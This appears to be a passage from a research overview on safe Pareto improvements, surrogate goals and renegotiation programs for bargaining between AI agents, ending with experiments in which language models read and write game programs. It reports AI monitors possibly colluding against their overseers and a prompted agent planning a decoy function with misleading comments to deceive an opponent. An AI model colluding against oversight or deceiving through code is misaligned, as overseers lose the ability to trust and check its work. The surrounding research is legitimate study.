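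Suppose the merchant's lawyer travels with the caravan and gets a fixed fee plus 10% of the altered payoffs, in which giving in to unarmed bandits counts as $3 and resisting them counts as −$2. The lawyer would lose 50 cents by resisting, but the merchant would gain $5, so he could secretly pay the lawyer a dollar to resist. Oesterheld's contracts therefore also rule out any other payments, and the other side would need some way to check for them.

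The contract doesn't stop a client from hiring a more aggressive lawyer. Oesterheld pointed out that many people would use their usual lawyer, and he doubted that it would be easy to tell how aggressive different lawyers are. Kovařík suspected that people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realize. I expect Kovařík's worry to matter more with AI agents, because an owner could run thousands of test negotiations with each candidate before choosing one.

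Oesterheld also gave the example of an agent that changes its own goals immediately. All its later decisions, including which assistants to use and which commitments to make, then follow from the new goals. He contrasted this with someone who plans to hand their resources to an AI in 20 years. Everything they do until then, including how they train their AI systems, may change because they know a surrogate goal will protect them later.

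Harder demands are also less of a problem in an isolated dispute. Kovařík describes the ideal case as a fairy who appears after both sides have sent their representatives and offers a contract that replaces the worst outcomes with better ones. Neither side could have prepared for her, because nobody knew she existed. A one-off agreement comes close to this if both sides had already chosen their negotiators for other reasons. But AI agents that use these agreements routinely will expect them.

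A different reply is that a target can adopt a surrogate goal alone, as Bob did. The caravan could announce that it will treat toy guns as real ones. Anyone hit by a foam dart will lie down until the robbery is over, and the caravan will resist toy guns exactly as often as it resists real ones. If the bandits switch to toy guns, nobody dies, and if they don't, the caravan is no worse off. This works only for harm that the bandits threaten to get their way, so it can't protect the goods, which they actually want.

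Kovařík answered that the merchant would still be tempted to order more resistance once the bandits had switched to toy guns. Bandits who foresee this will keep their real guns. If each side believes it is committing first, the merchant toughens his instructions, the bandits bring real guns, and people get shot. Oesterheld and colleagues say surrogate goals have the advantage of not harming the other player, unlike a commitment never to give in. But a merchant who orders resistance because the guns are toys has in effect committed never to give in.

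Defenders of the unilateral approach reply that the commitment should cover how often the caravan resists, and that an agent is badly designed if it would break that commitment as soon as the real guns were gone. A trading company known for keeping this commitment could even gain an advantage, because bandits would bring toy guns for its caravans and real ones for everyone else's. Competition would then favour restraint, but only if the bandits could tell the companies apart.

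### Participation independence and foreknowledge independence

An agent that fears inflated demands can refuse to join unless the other side's demands pass some test. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes two tests and leaves open which one agents would use. An agent satisfies participation independence if it makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused the SPI. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that the other side would refuse.

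An agent can pass the first test and fail the second. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an agent that demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the other side wouldn't take part. Alice would be such an agent if she expected Bob to join and therefore wrote a program that demands $600 whatever he does.

With the earlier numbers, Bob's expected payoffs depend on Alice's program like this:

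| What Alice's program demands | If Bob joins | If Bob refuses | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 in either case | $480 | $450 | Both |
| $600 in either case | $370 | $280 | Participation independence only |
| $600 if he joins, $500 if he refuses | $370 | $450 | Neither |

The argument for participation independence is that it keeps joining from weakening Bob's bargaining position. If Alice's program satisfies it, Bob faces the same demand either way and does better by joining. If the program raises the demand only when he joins, he does better by refusing. Each of them then expects $450, instead of the $480 each would expect if Bob joined and the demand were $500. In the setting that DiGiovanni and colleagues study, participation independence and some assumptions about agents' beliefs are enough to make each agent prefer to join.

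But Bob joins in the second row only because refusing would be even worse. He would have preferred a world in which nobody had heard of SPIs, where he expected $450. The bandits are in the same position. The merchant passes the first test because he orders resistance whether or not they sign, and they sign because −1 is better than −2. He fails the second test because he would have told the caravan to give in if he had known that the bandits would stay armed.

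The formal definitions in the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda make the difference clearer. Let pᵢ be the program that agent i chooses before the SPI changes it, let f(p)ᵢ be the changed program, and let d stand for the demands that a program makes. Both tests require that the SPI itself preserve demands, so that

d(f(p)ᵢ) = d(pᵢ).

Participation independence also requires that pᵢ be the program the agent would have chosen if the others had used their unchanged programs. Foreknowledge independence requires that pᵢ be the program the agent would have chosen if it had believed the others would use their unchanged programs. When agents submit their programs at the same time, none of them can respond to what the others actually do, so this part of participation independence holds automatically. Their beliefs about each other can still influence what they choose, so Alice can demand $600 without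 violating this requirement. The agenda describes these definitions as provisional.

The case for requiring foreknowledge independence is less settled, although the Center on Long-Term Risk reports that some researchers consider it important. Baumann's idea of threatener-neutrality helped inspire the requirement. One argument for it is that an agent meeting the requirement does no extra damage when it encounters others that don't use SPIs. Suppose Bob's program is too old to take part. If Alice demands $600 because she expected him to join, they have a real fight 30% of the time instead of 10%. Alice expects $420 and Bob $280, so both are worse off than if she had never considered an SPI. With these numbers, she is tempted to demand $600 whenever she thinks Bob is more likely than not to join.

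Bob might also benefit from a policy of refusing anyone who fails the second test. If Alice knows about this policy, she expects $420 from demanding $600, because he will refuse the SPI, and $480 from demanding $500, so she demands $500. But the policy requires Bob to tell whether she passes. He can check for participation independence by working out how her code would respond to a program that refuses the SPI, but foreknowledge independence concerns code she would have written in other circumstances, which he can't read. Foreknowledge independence may also require AI developers to plan more carefully which decisions they make and in what order, so the Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find out whether it is necessary.

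### The justification gap

Even if everyone knew the default strategies, it would be unclear why agents should compare an SPI only with those. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and SPIs. An SPI is better than the default, but a player might prefer some third strategy to both.

In the desert example, Bobbesia's parliament might prefer to give up its army without telling its commission to treat an unarmed clash as a war. The commission would then have less reason to limit its demands. This won't work if Aliceland has already made its program depend on an exact match. But the proof that the agreement is an SPI doesn't show why Bobbesia should accept those terms instead of committing to different ones first.

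In the notation used earlier, every player does at least as well with G′ as with G. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that some player might do better with another game G* that the players could have given their representatives.

One way to close the gap is to find a change that improves on every possible starting strategy, so that none of them has to serve as the default. DiGiovanni and colleagues define an SPI this way. A merchant who would rather order his caravan to resist can then start from that strategy, and adding the SPI still leaves nobody worse off.

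This gives players a reason to add the SPI to the strategy they already planned, but it doesn't stop them from choosing a different starting strategy because the SPI is available. So closing the gap this way leaves the moral hazard in place.

### Why the surrogate goal should come first

Oesterheld also suggests that an agent adopt its surrogate goal first and only then decide whether to make any other commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that, in this order, whoever sets the demands has something to lose if someone carries out a threat, which isn't the case when the demands come first.

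In Bob's original dispute with Alice, the ads would cost him $300 and leaving the market would cost him $200. If there is an 80% chance that she is serious, an agent that already minds burned money as much as ads expects refusal to cost it $240 (80% of $300), so it gives in, just as it would have to a threat of ads. But if Bob decides how the agent will respond before it adopts the goal, he knows that burned money costs him nothing. He tells it to refuse every time, and adopting the goal afterwards doesn't change that response. If Alice sees this, she will go back to threatening the ads.

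Honesty might also be easier to verify if Bob first gives his agent a surrogate goal and then hands over every relevant decision. Alice may then only need to check that the agent has the goal, rather than work out what it would have demanded without surrogate goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists this as a question for further research. The handover would have to be complete, because Bob could use any decision he kept to make the agent tougher.

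If surrogate goals have to come before other commitments, agents can miss their chance to adopt them. An AI that has already bound itself to a demand may be unable to undo that commitment. Developers could also block surrogate goals by accident. As a precaution against misalignment, they might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests letting an AI adopt surrogate goals without approval when it can't reach any humans.

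Rushing to commit is also risky, as with the two AIs that each locked in a demand for 60% before seeing the other's. *Boomerang* proposes a protocol for such races. Each commitment becomes binding a fixed time after an agent publishes it, and the agent can withdraw it before then. Each agent submits an encrypted final decision, which may depend on another agent's decision only if the other agent's commitment becomes binding first.

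In the proposal's example, two players in a game of Chicken each lose 100 if they crash. A player who dares while the other swerves gets 10, and the one who swerves loses 20. Alice commits to daring, and Bob does the same a second later because he hasn't yet seen her commitment. If commitments were binding immediately, they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can decide to withdraw his commitment if Alice doesn't withdraw hers, so he swerves and loses 20. Both can do better if another rule lets Alice's decision depend on a later offer from Bob. In that case both stop, Bob publicly admits that Alice is the braver driver, and he pays her 1. She gets 11 in total, and he loses only 1.

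A waiting period like this could let an agent withdraw a hasty demand, adopt a surrogate goal, and then set the demand again. But the protocol works only if binding commitments are much harder to make anywhere else, which is the hardest part to arrange, according to the proposal. The waiting period may also create some moral hazard of its own, because Bob has less reason to hesitate before committing to dare if he knows he will have a minute to change his mind.

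## Programs that renegotiate, and when each side prefers to join

An SPI leaves every agent at least as well off if all of them use it. But each agent decides for itself whether to join, usually without knowing what the others will do, and it may have reasons to stay out. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes three risks. The first is that others who join may demand more because they expect the agreement to soften any conflict. The second is that others who stay out may demand more, perhaps because they see a willingness to compromise as weakness. The third is that agents who all want an SPI may insist on different ones and end up with none.

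DiGiovanni and colleagues describe conditions under which agents avoid all three, so that each agent prefers to join. Their agents use renegotiation programs, which keep their original demands and switch to a better outcome if those demands clash.

### A renegotiation program step by step

Suppose the two assistants who failed to schedule a meeting work for Alice and Bob. As before, slot 1 is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, slot 2 is worth 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both sides get nothing. Alice's default program is "always slot 1" and Bob's is "always slot 2".

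Alice can turn her default program into a renegotiation program by adding a renegotiation function. This is a rule that takes any outcome and returns one that is at least as good for both players, and that is better for someone in at least one case. Her function replaces every mismatch with slot 3 and leaves the other outcomes alone. Her program then works like this:

1. Read Bob's program and check whether it is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, go to step 6.
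2. Work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Apply Alice's renegotiation function and Bob's to that outcome, and compare the results.
4. If the results are the same, play Alice's part in the new outcome.
5. If they differ, play what Alice's default program would have played against Bob's default program.
6. If Bob's program doesn't renegotiate, run Alice's default program against it.

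If Bob's program has the same structure and the same function, the default programs clash, both functions return slot 3, and each player gets 1 instead of 0. If Bob's default program instead yields to Alice, step 2 gives slot 1, the functions do not change that outcome, and Alice gets 3.

Bob can also see from the code that joining won't make Alice's demand harder. If he joins, her demand comes from running "always slot 1" against his default program. If he submits his default program on its own, step 6 does the same thing. Her program therefore satisfies participation independence.

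Suppose Alice instead writes a program that insists on slot 1 against anyone who renegotiates but accepts slot 2 from anyone who doesn't. Bob's program could detect this by running hers twice, once on itself and once on a copy of itself without the renegotiation steps. In the formal model, step 1 already detects it, because her program doesn't use the same default program in both cases and so doesn't count as a renegotiation program. Bob's program then refuses to renegotiate and insists on slot 2. But Alice's program insists on slot 1, so Bob gets nothing, while he would have got 3 with a program that had no renegotiation steps. Since detecting a program like Alice's isn't enough to protect Bob, DiGiovanni and colleagues need an assumption about how likely he thinks he is to face one.

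### Why joining costs nothing if nobody punishes it

They assume that players are certain that nobody will punish renegotiation. Let R_A be Alice's renegotiation program and D_A the default program inside it, and let P_B be any program that she thinks Bob might use. If R_A and P_B don't end up renegotiating with each other, then

P_B(R_A) = P_B(D_A),

where P_B(R_A) is the slot that Bob's program picks when it reads R_A. In words, Bob's program treats Alice the same whether or not she has added the renegotiation steps. Her own default program must be equally even-handed. If it is her best choice given her beliefs, and Bob's program is a renegotiation program R_B with default D_B, then

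D_A(R_B) = D_A(D_B).

DiGiovanni and colleagues defend this by arguing that it would be odd for Bob's program to respond differently to two programs that respond identically to it.

Suppose D_A is the program Alice would otherwise submit. To see whether she should submit R_A instead, we can compare the two against each kind of program Bob might have:

- **Bob's program doesn't renegotiate.** R_A runs D_A against it, so Alice picks the slot she would have picked anyway. By the first equation, so does Bob. The outcome is the same.
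- **Bob's program renegotiates, but the proposals differ.** The players end up with D_A(D_B) and D_B(D_A). If Alice had submitted D_A alone, she would have picked D_A(R_B), which is the same slot by the second equation. Bob's program would have noticed that hers doesn't renegotiate and would have picked D_B(D_A). Again, the outcome is the same.
- **The proposals match.** Without renegotiation, the outcome would again have been D_A(D_B) and D_B(D_A). The players replace it with one that is at least as good for both.

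R_A is therefore at least as good for Alice as D_A against every program she thinks Bob might use, so its expected payoff is at least as high whatever probabilities she gives those programs. The same argument applies to Bob. Their beliefs about each other don't have to be accurate, as long as neither expects punishment. If they also choose to renegotiate when the expected payoffs are equal, both will join.

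For example, suppose Alice thinks there is a 70% chance that Bob's program yields to "always slot 1", a 20% chance that it insists on slot 2 and doesn't renegotiate, and a 10% chance that it insists on slot 2 but will fall back to slot 3. Her default program earns her 2.1 on average (70% of 3). Renegotiation raises this to 2.2.

The assumption is more demanding than it looks because it requires programs that respond to what Alice's code does, not just to how she wrote it. In the original example, Bob's yielding program gives way only if Alice's code is exactly "always slot 1". Once she adds the renegotiation steps, her code no longer matches, so a version of his program that checks for that exact text would choose slot 2. Her average payoff would then fall from 2.1 to 0.1, which would violate the first equation even though Bob wouldn't be punishing her on purpose.

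### Sets of acceptable outcomes

The argument for joining works for any renegotiation function, so Alice can't use it to decide which one to choose. She might replace every clash with slot 1, while Bob replaces every clash with slot 2. Both would have joined, but their proposals wouldn't match, so they would still get nothing.

DiGiovanni and colleagues' second algorithm reduces this problem by letting each program accept a set of outcomes instead of proposing one. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. The rule never picks an outcome if another is better for one player and no worse for the other. The table gives the payoffs after a clash, with Alice's first.

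| | Alice accepts only slot 1 | Alice accepts slots 1 and 3 | Alice accepts all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob accepts only slot 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Bob accepts slots 2 and 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Bob accepts all three | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 or 1, 3 |

For any fixed set of slots that Bob accepts, Alice does at least as well by accepting slots 1 and 3 as by accepting only slot 1. If he refuses slot 1, she can still meet him in slot 3, and if he accepts it, she still gets her favourite slot.

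The players have to use the same rule for picking an outcome from the overlap, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing the rule won't cause another conflict. Under any rule, players can adjust their sets to produce the outcome they would have reached under a different one. Neither player therefore has a reason to insist on a particular rule, and agreeing on one is like agreeing on a programming language.

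Adding an outcome can backfire if a program accepts it from everyone. Suppose that after a clash, Alice and Bob would both accept a lottery with an 80% chance of slot 1 and a 20% chance of no meeting. This is worth 2.4 to Alice and 0.8 to Bob. If Bob also accepts slot 3 and Alice adds it to her set, the rule may pick slot 3, because Bob prefers it. Alice's payoff then falls from 2.4 to 1. She would like to accept slot 3 only if Bob's program would otherwise leave her with nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program's set depend on how the other program chooses its own set. They call this conditional set-valued renegotiation.

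### The Pareto meet minimum

An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. In the meeting game, slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between those two are efficient. Alice's lowest payoff among these outcomes is 1, and so is Bob's. This pair of payoffs, 1 and 1, is the Pareto meet minimum. Slot 3 gives them these payoffs, although it isn't efficient.

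DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players can secure at least these payoffs without agreeing on an SPI beforehand. Each player takes the outcome a that its program would otherwise have reached and adds certain improvements on it to its set. Alice adds every outcome x for which

u_A(x) ≥ max(m_A, u_A(a)) and u_B(x) = max(m_B, u_B(a)),

where u_A and u_B are the players' payoffs and m_A and m_B are their minimum payoffs. She therefore raises Bob to his minimum if he is below it, but gives him nothing beyond that. After a clash that would have left both with nothing, she adds slot 1, slot 3 and all lotteries between them. Bob adds slot 2, slot 3 and all lotteries between those. The only outcome that both add is slot 3.

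The theorem needs the earlier no-punishment assumption, adapted to programs with sets, and another one about these additions. Let S_B(S_A) be the set that Bob's program accepts when Alice's program uses the rule S_A, and let S_A⁺ be her rule with the additions. Alice must be certain that

S_B(S_A⁺) = S_B(S_A) ∪ V,

where V contains only outcomes that she added, and may be empty. In other words, Bob's program may respond to her additions by accepting some of them, but it doesn't withdraw anything it would have accepted before.

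The rule for picking from the overlap must also be what DiGiovanni and colleagues call transitive. If the players add outcomes that are all at least as good for both of them as the rule's previous pick, the new pick must also be at least as good for both as the previous one.

Under these assumptions, Alice can't lose by making the additions. If Bob's program accepts none of them, the overlap and the outcome stay the same. If it accepts some, the overlap grows only by outcomes that are at least as good as a for both players. If they had already agreed on a, the transitive rule can't pick anything worse for either of them. If they had failed to agree, the rule now picks one of the additions. The same reasoning applies to Bob.

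Now suppose both players have made the additions and one still ends up below the minimum. Both sets would then contain an outcome that gives each player at least the minimum, and the rule would have picked such an outcome. This is a contradiction, so both players get at least 1.

This result also depends on how players break ties. By a similar argument, Alice loses nothing by adding only slot 1, her favourite outcome. But if Bob added only slot 2, they would still clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players accept more outcomes whenever doing so doesn't lower their expected payoff. If Alice thinks Bob might accept slot 3 but not slot 1, she has a positive reason to include slot 3.

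### How much the guarantee is worth

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the guarantee leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. This is valuable when conflict is worse than surrender. Suppose Alice and Bob can divide a $1,000 market in any way, and a clash would cost each $500. The worst efficient outcome for either is getting none of the market, so the guarantee turns a loss of $500 into a payoff of zero.

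The theorem's guarantee doesn't help when conflict is less bad than surrender. In the earlier advertising war that destroyed a fifth of the market, an agent that didn't yet know its own strength expected $400 from fighting. The Pareto meet minimum is still zero, so the theorem guarantees that agent nothing beyond the $400 it already expected. The players might still agree on something better, depending on what they accept.

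Negotiating for longer doesn't necessarily help. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider programs that renegotiate over many rounds, with each round making at least one player strictly better off. Suppose each player expects that if it keeps making tiny concessions, the other will give way almost completely by the last round. Both then make tiny concessions, and in the meeting game they would each finish barely above 1. Such beliefs can keep the players arbitrarily close to the minimum, however many rounds there are.

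Alice could try to do better by accepting more outcomes after a clash, including slot 2, but the last column of the table shows how Bob could exploit this. If he accepts all three slots, the rule may pick slot 1, which gives him only 1, whereas he is sure to get 3 if he refuses slot 1. A program that can read Alice's set therefore has a reason to become less flexible towards her. If she accepts only slots 1 and 3, refusing slot 1 can't get Bob more than 1, because no outcome she accepts gives him more.

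### Objections raised in 2026

This last argument explains why Bob gains nothing by becoming less flexible, but he may not lose anything either. If Alice accepts only slot 1, Bob gets nothing if he refuses it, so he has a reason to accept it. Once she also accepts slot 3, he gets 1 whether or not he accepts slot 1. He can therefore drop slot 1 without losing anything, and Alice gets 1 instead of 3. The Center on Long-Term Risk credits this objection to Lukas Finnveden and says that the second algorithm needs reworking because it offers its fallback unconditionally. The theorem is still valid if Alice is certain that Bob won't withdraw anything, but she has less reason to be certain.

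Under the proposed fix, Alice's program would offer to accept slot 3 only if Bob's program would have accepted just as much without that offer. If Bob dropped slot 1 because of her offer, he would lose the fallback and get 0 instead of 1. If he would never have accepted slot 1 anyway, he could still have slot 3. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this fix looks straightforward but has not yet confirmed that it works formally.

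Another objection is that agents may judge others by coarse signs. The no-punishment assumption makes most sense if Bob's program responds to exactly how Alice's program would treat it. But Bob may worry that Alice could exploit such a program, just as "always slot 1" exploits a program that yields to it. He may prefer a cruder rule based only on whether she uses SPIs at all. If he doesn't use SPIs himself, his program might then stand firm against anyone who does. Conditional offers don't deter him from this, because he isn't trying to qualify for a fallback.

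Even a small risk of this could keep Alice out. With the probabilities used earlier, joining raises her payoff by 1 in 10% of cases, but lowers it by 3 whenever a program that would have yielded stands firm because she joined. She should stay out if she thinks the chance of that is above about 3%. The Center on Long-Term Risk does not yet have a fix for this, and plans to study how much the results depend on the assumption.

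The proofs also assume that the players commit independently of each other. In practice, Bob might publish "always slot 2" before Alice has chosen her program. She would then do best to accept slot 2, so Bob wouldn't need a fallback. More speculatively, advanced AIs might respond both to another agent's commitment and to the beliefs or style of reasoning behind it. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument doesn't depend on simultaneous commitment, but says it needs to check this more carefully. If joining turns out to be less attractive for whoever moves second, an agent that waits too long could lose its chance of an SPI.

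Finally, each program must be able to verify what the other would have done in other circumstances. Without this, Alice can't tell whether Bob's demand would have been softer if she had stayed out. The conditional fallback makes verification even more important, because her program also has to work out what his would have accepted if she hadn't offered slot 3. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to investigate whether surrogate goals, combined with the full handover of decisions described earlier, could avoid this requirement.

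Real agents will often know much less about each other than these programs do. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) model programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium, and simulated populations also settled on more cooperation. They see this partly as a danger, because AI systems meant to check each other's work could use the same transparency to collude against their overseers. Developers may therefore have a reason to withhold the access that renegotiation requires.

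### Private payoffs

All of these results assume that both sides know all the payoffs, so they don't show that agents with private types would report them honestly.

Bob could gain from a lie in the meeting game. Suppose he falsely claims he will be on a plane during slot 1. If Alice believes him, she will think slot 2 is the only efficient outcome left, since slot 3 is no better for her and worse for him. The Pareto meet minimum then appears to be 1 for her and 3 for him. The fallback, which was meant to protect both players, would then give Bob his favourite slot. Alice's assistant could read his whole program and still not learn that there is no flight.

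DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that adding conditional disclosure could extend SPIs to games with private information. Bob's assistant might then show his calendar only to a program that had committed to using it in an agreed way. They leave this extension to future work, and it would cover only facts that Bob can prove.

### Language models that read and write programs

Several experiments test whether language models have some of the skills these agreements would require. None includes renegotiation programs, and most use variants of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the difficulty is trust. In the meeting game, the players also disagree about which efficient outcome to choose.

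Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand strategic code, using 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model read a program's code and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best of the 12 models, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and strategy names removed, and 84% of the time with all names in the code replaced by meaningless strings. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

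This task resembles a renegotiating agent's, because both involve working out how a program would respond to a particular opponent. An error rate of 12% would be too high for Alice in the earlier example, where a 3% chance of provoking a tougher response was enough to stop her from joining. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But Bob might be trying to mislead, unlike the people who wrote these programs.

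Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, each agent saw the other's previous program and wrote a new one, which could also read the opponent's current code while playing. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their score, others to do so cooperatively and without deception, and others to deceive whenever it helped. The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and can harm each other by taking coins of the other player's colour.

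The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation, according to GPT-4o's classification of the programs. They were also the only ones that often used feints, meaning code designed mainly to mislead. Yet they didn't score much higher than their opponents. They and the pure score-maximizers exploited the cooperative agents only moderately.

One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned to simulate its opponent's next move and hide this behind a decoy function called "naive_greedy_move", with comments describing the program as a slightly improved simple rule. The program it then wrote did simulate the opponent, but it left out the decoy and the comments. The planned trick would have been more likely to fool a reader who trusted names and comments than one who ran the code.

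The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents still responded to each other, since GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the later programs as developed independently of the opponent's previous program. They mostly adapted between stages instead of having their programs inspect the opponent's code during play. This works in repeated games, but two AIs in a single high-stakes dispute would have no earlier stages to learn from.

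Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average scores to simulate populations in which more successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, pure score-maximizers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents could be stable, but so could a population of deceptive ones.

In a separate test, two copies of DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, not just identical ones. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, 85.5% of their moves were cooperative. After a round in which both had cooperated, both cooperated again in 305 out of 306 cases. This suggests that agents may not need to agree on an exact text, as the copy-checking program requires. However, the prompt encouraged programs that start by cooperating and fall back on simple reciprocity if their analysis of the code is inconclusive. Two programs that only cooperated first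 and then reciprocated would also cooperate steadily, so it is unclear how much reading the code contributed.

Strategies can also be written in ordinary language. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tested nine such strategies in a game where one player decides whether to split a sum equally or take all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and applied the decider's. The strategy that shared with exactly those who would share with it scored highest, with 59.1 points. Always sharing earned 48.1, and always taking earned 40.4, the lowest score. Two other leading models made the same decision as Claude in 79 and 78 of the 81 pairings.

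The runner-up judged other strategies by a coarse sign, refusing to share with any it classed as too generous to exploiters. It took everything from four strategies that shared with it, and still finished only 0.05 points behind the winner. So an agent may profit from judging others by a general label, even if the label leads it to exploit agents that treat it well. Being misread also hurt a strategy's score in this game, because losing one share from another player lowered the score about five times as much as sharing once did.

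In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program as the best response to its opponent's current code, using the resulting scores and automatic bug checks. This method solved several standard coordination games and a cooperative food-gathering task. In the meeting game, though, the best response to "always slot 2" is slot 2, so an agent that adapts this way would reward an opponent that refuses to adapt.

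Agents also have to think of using an SPI. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's informal experience, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background. The center plans to test how often models recommend commitments that would rule out an SPI later, and whether giving them material on SPIs is enough to prevent this.
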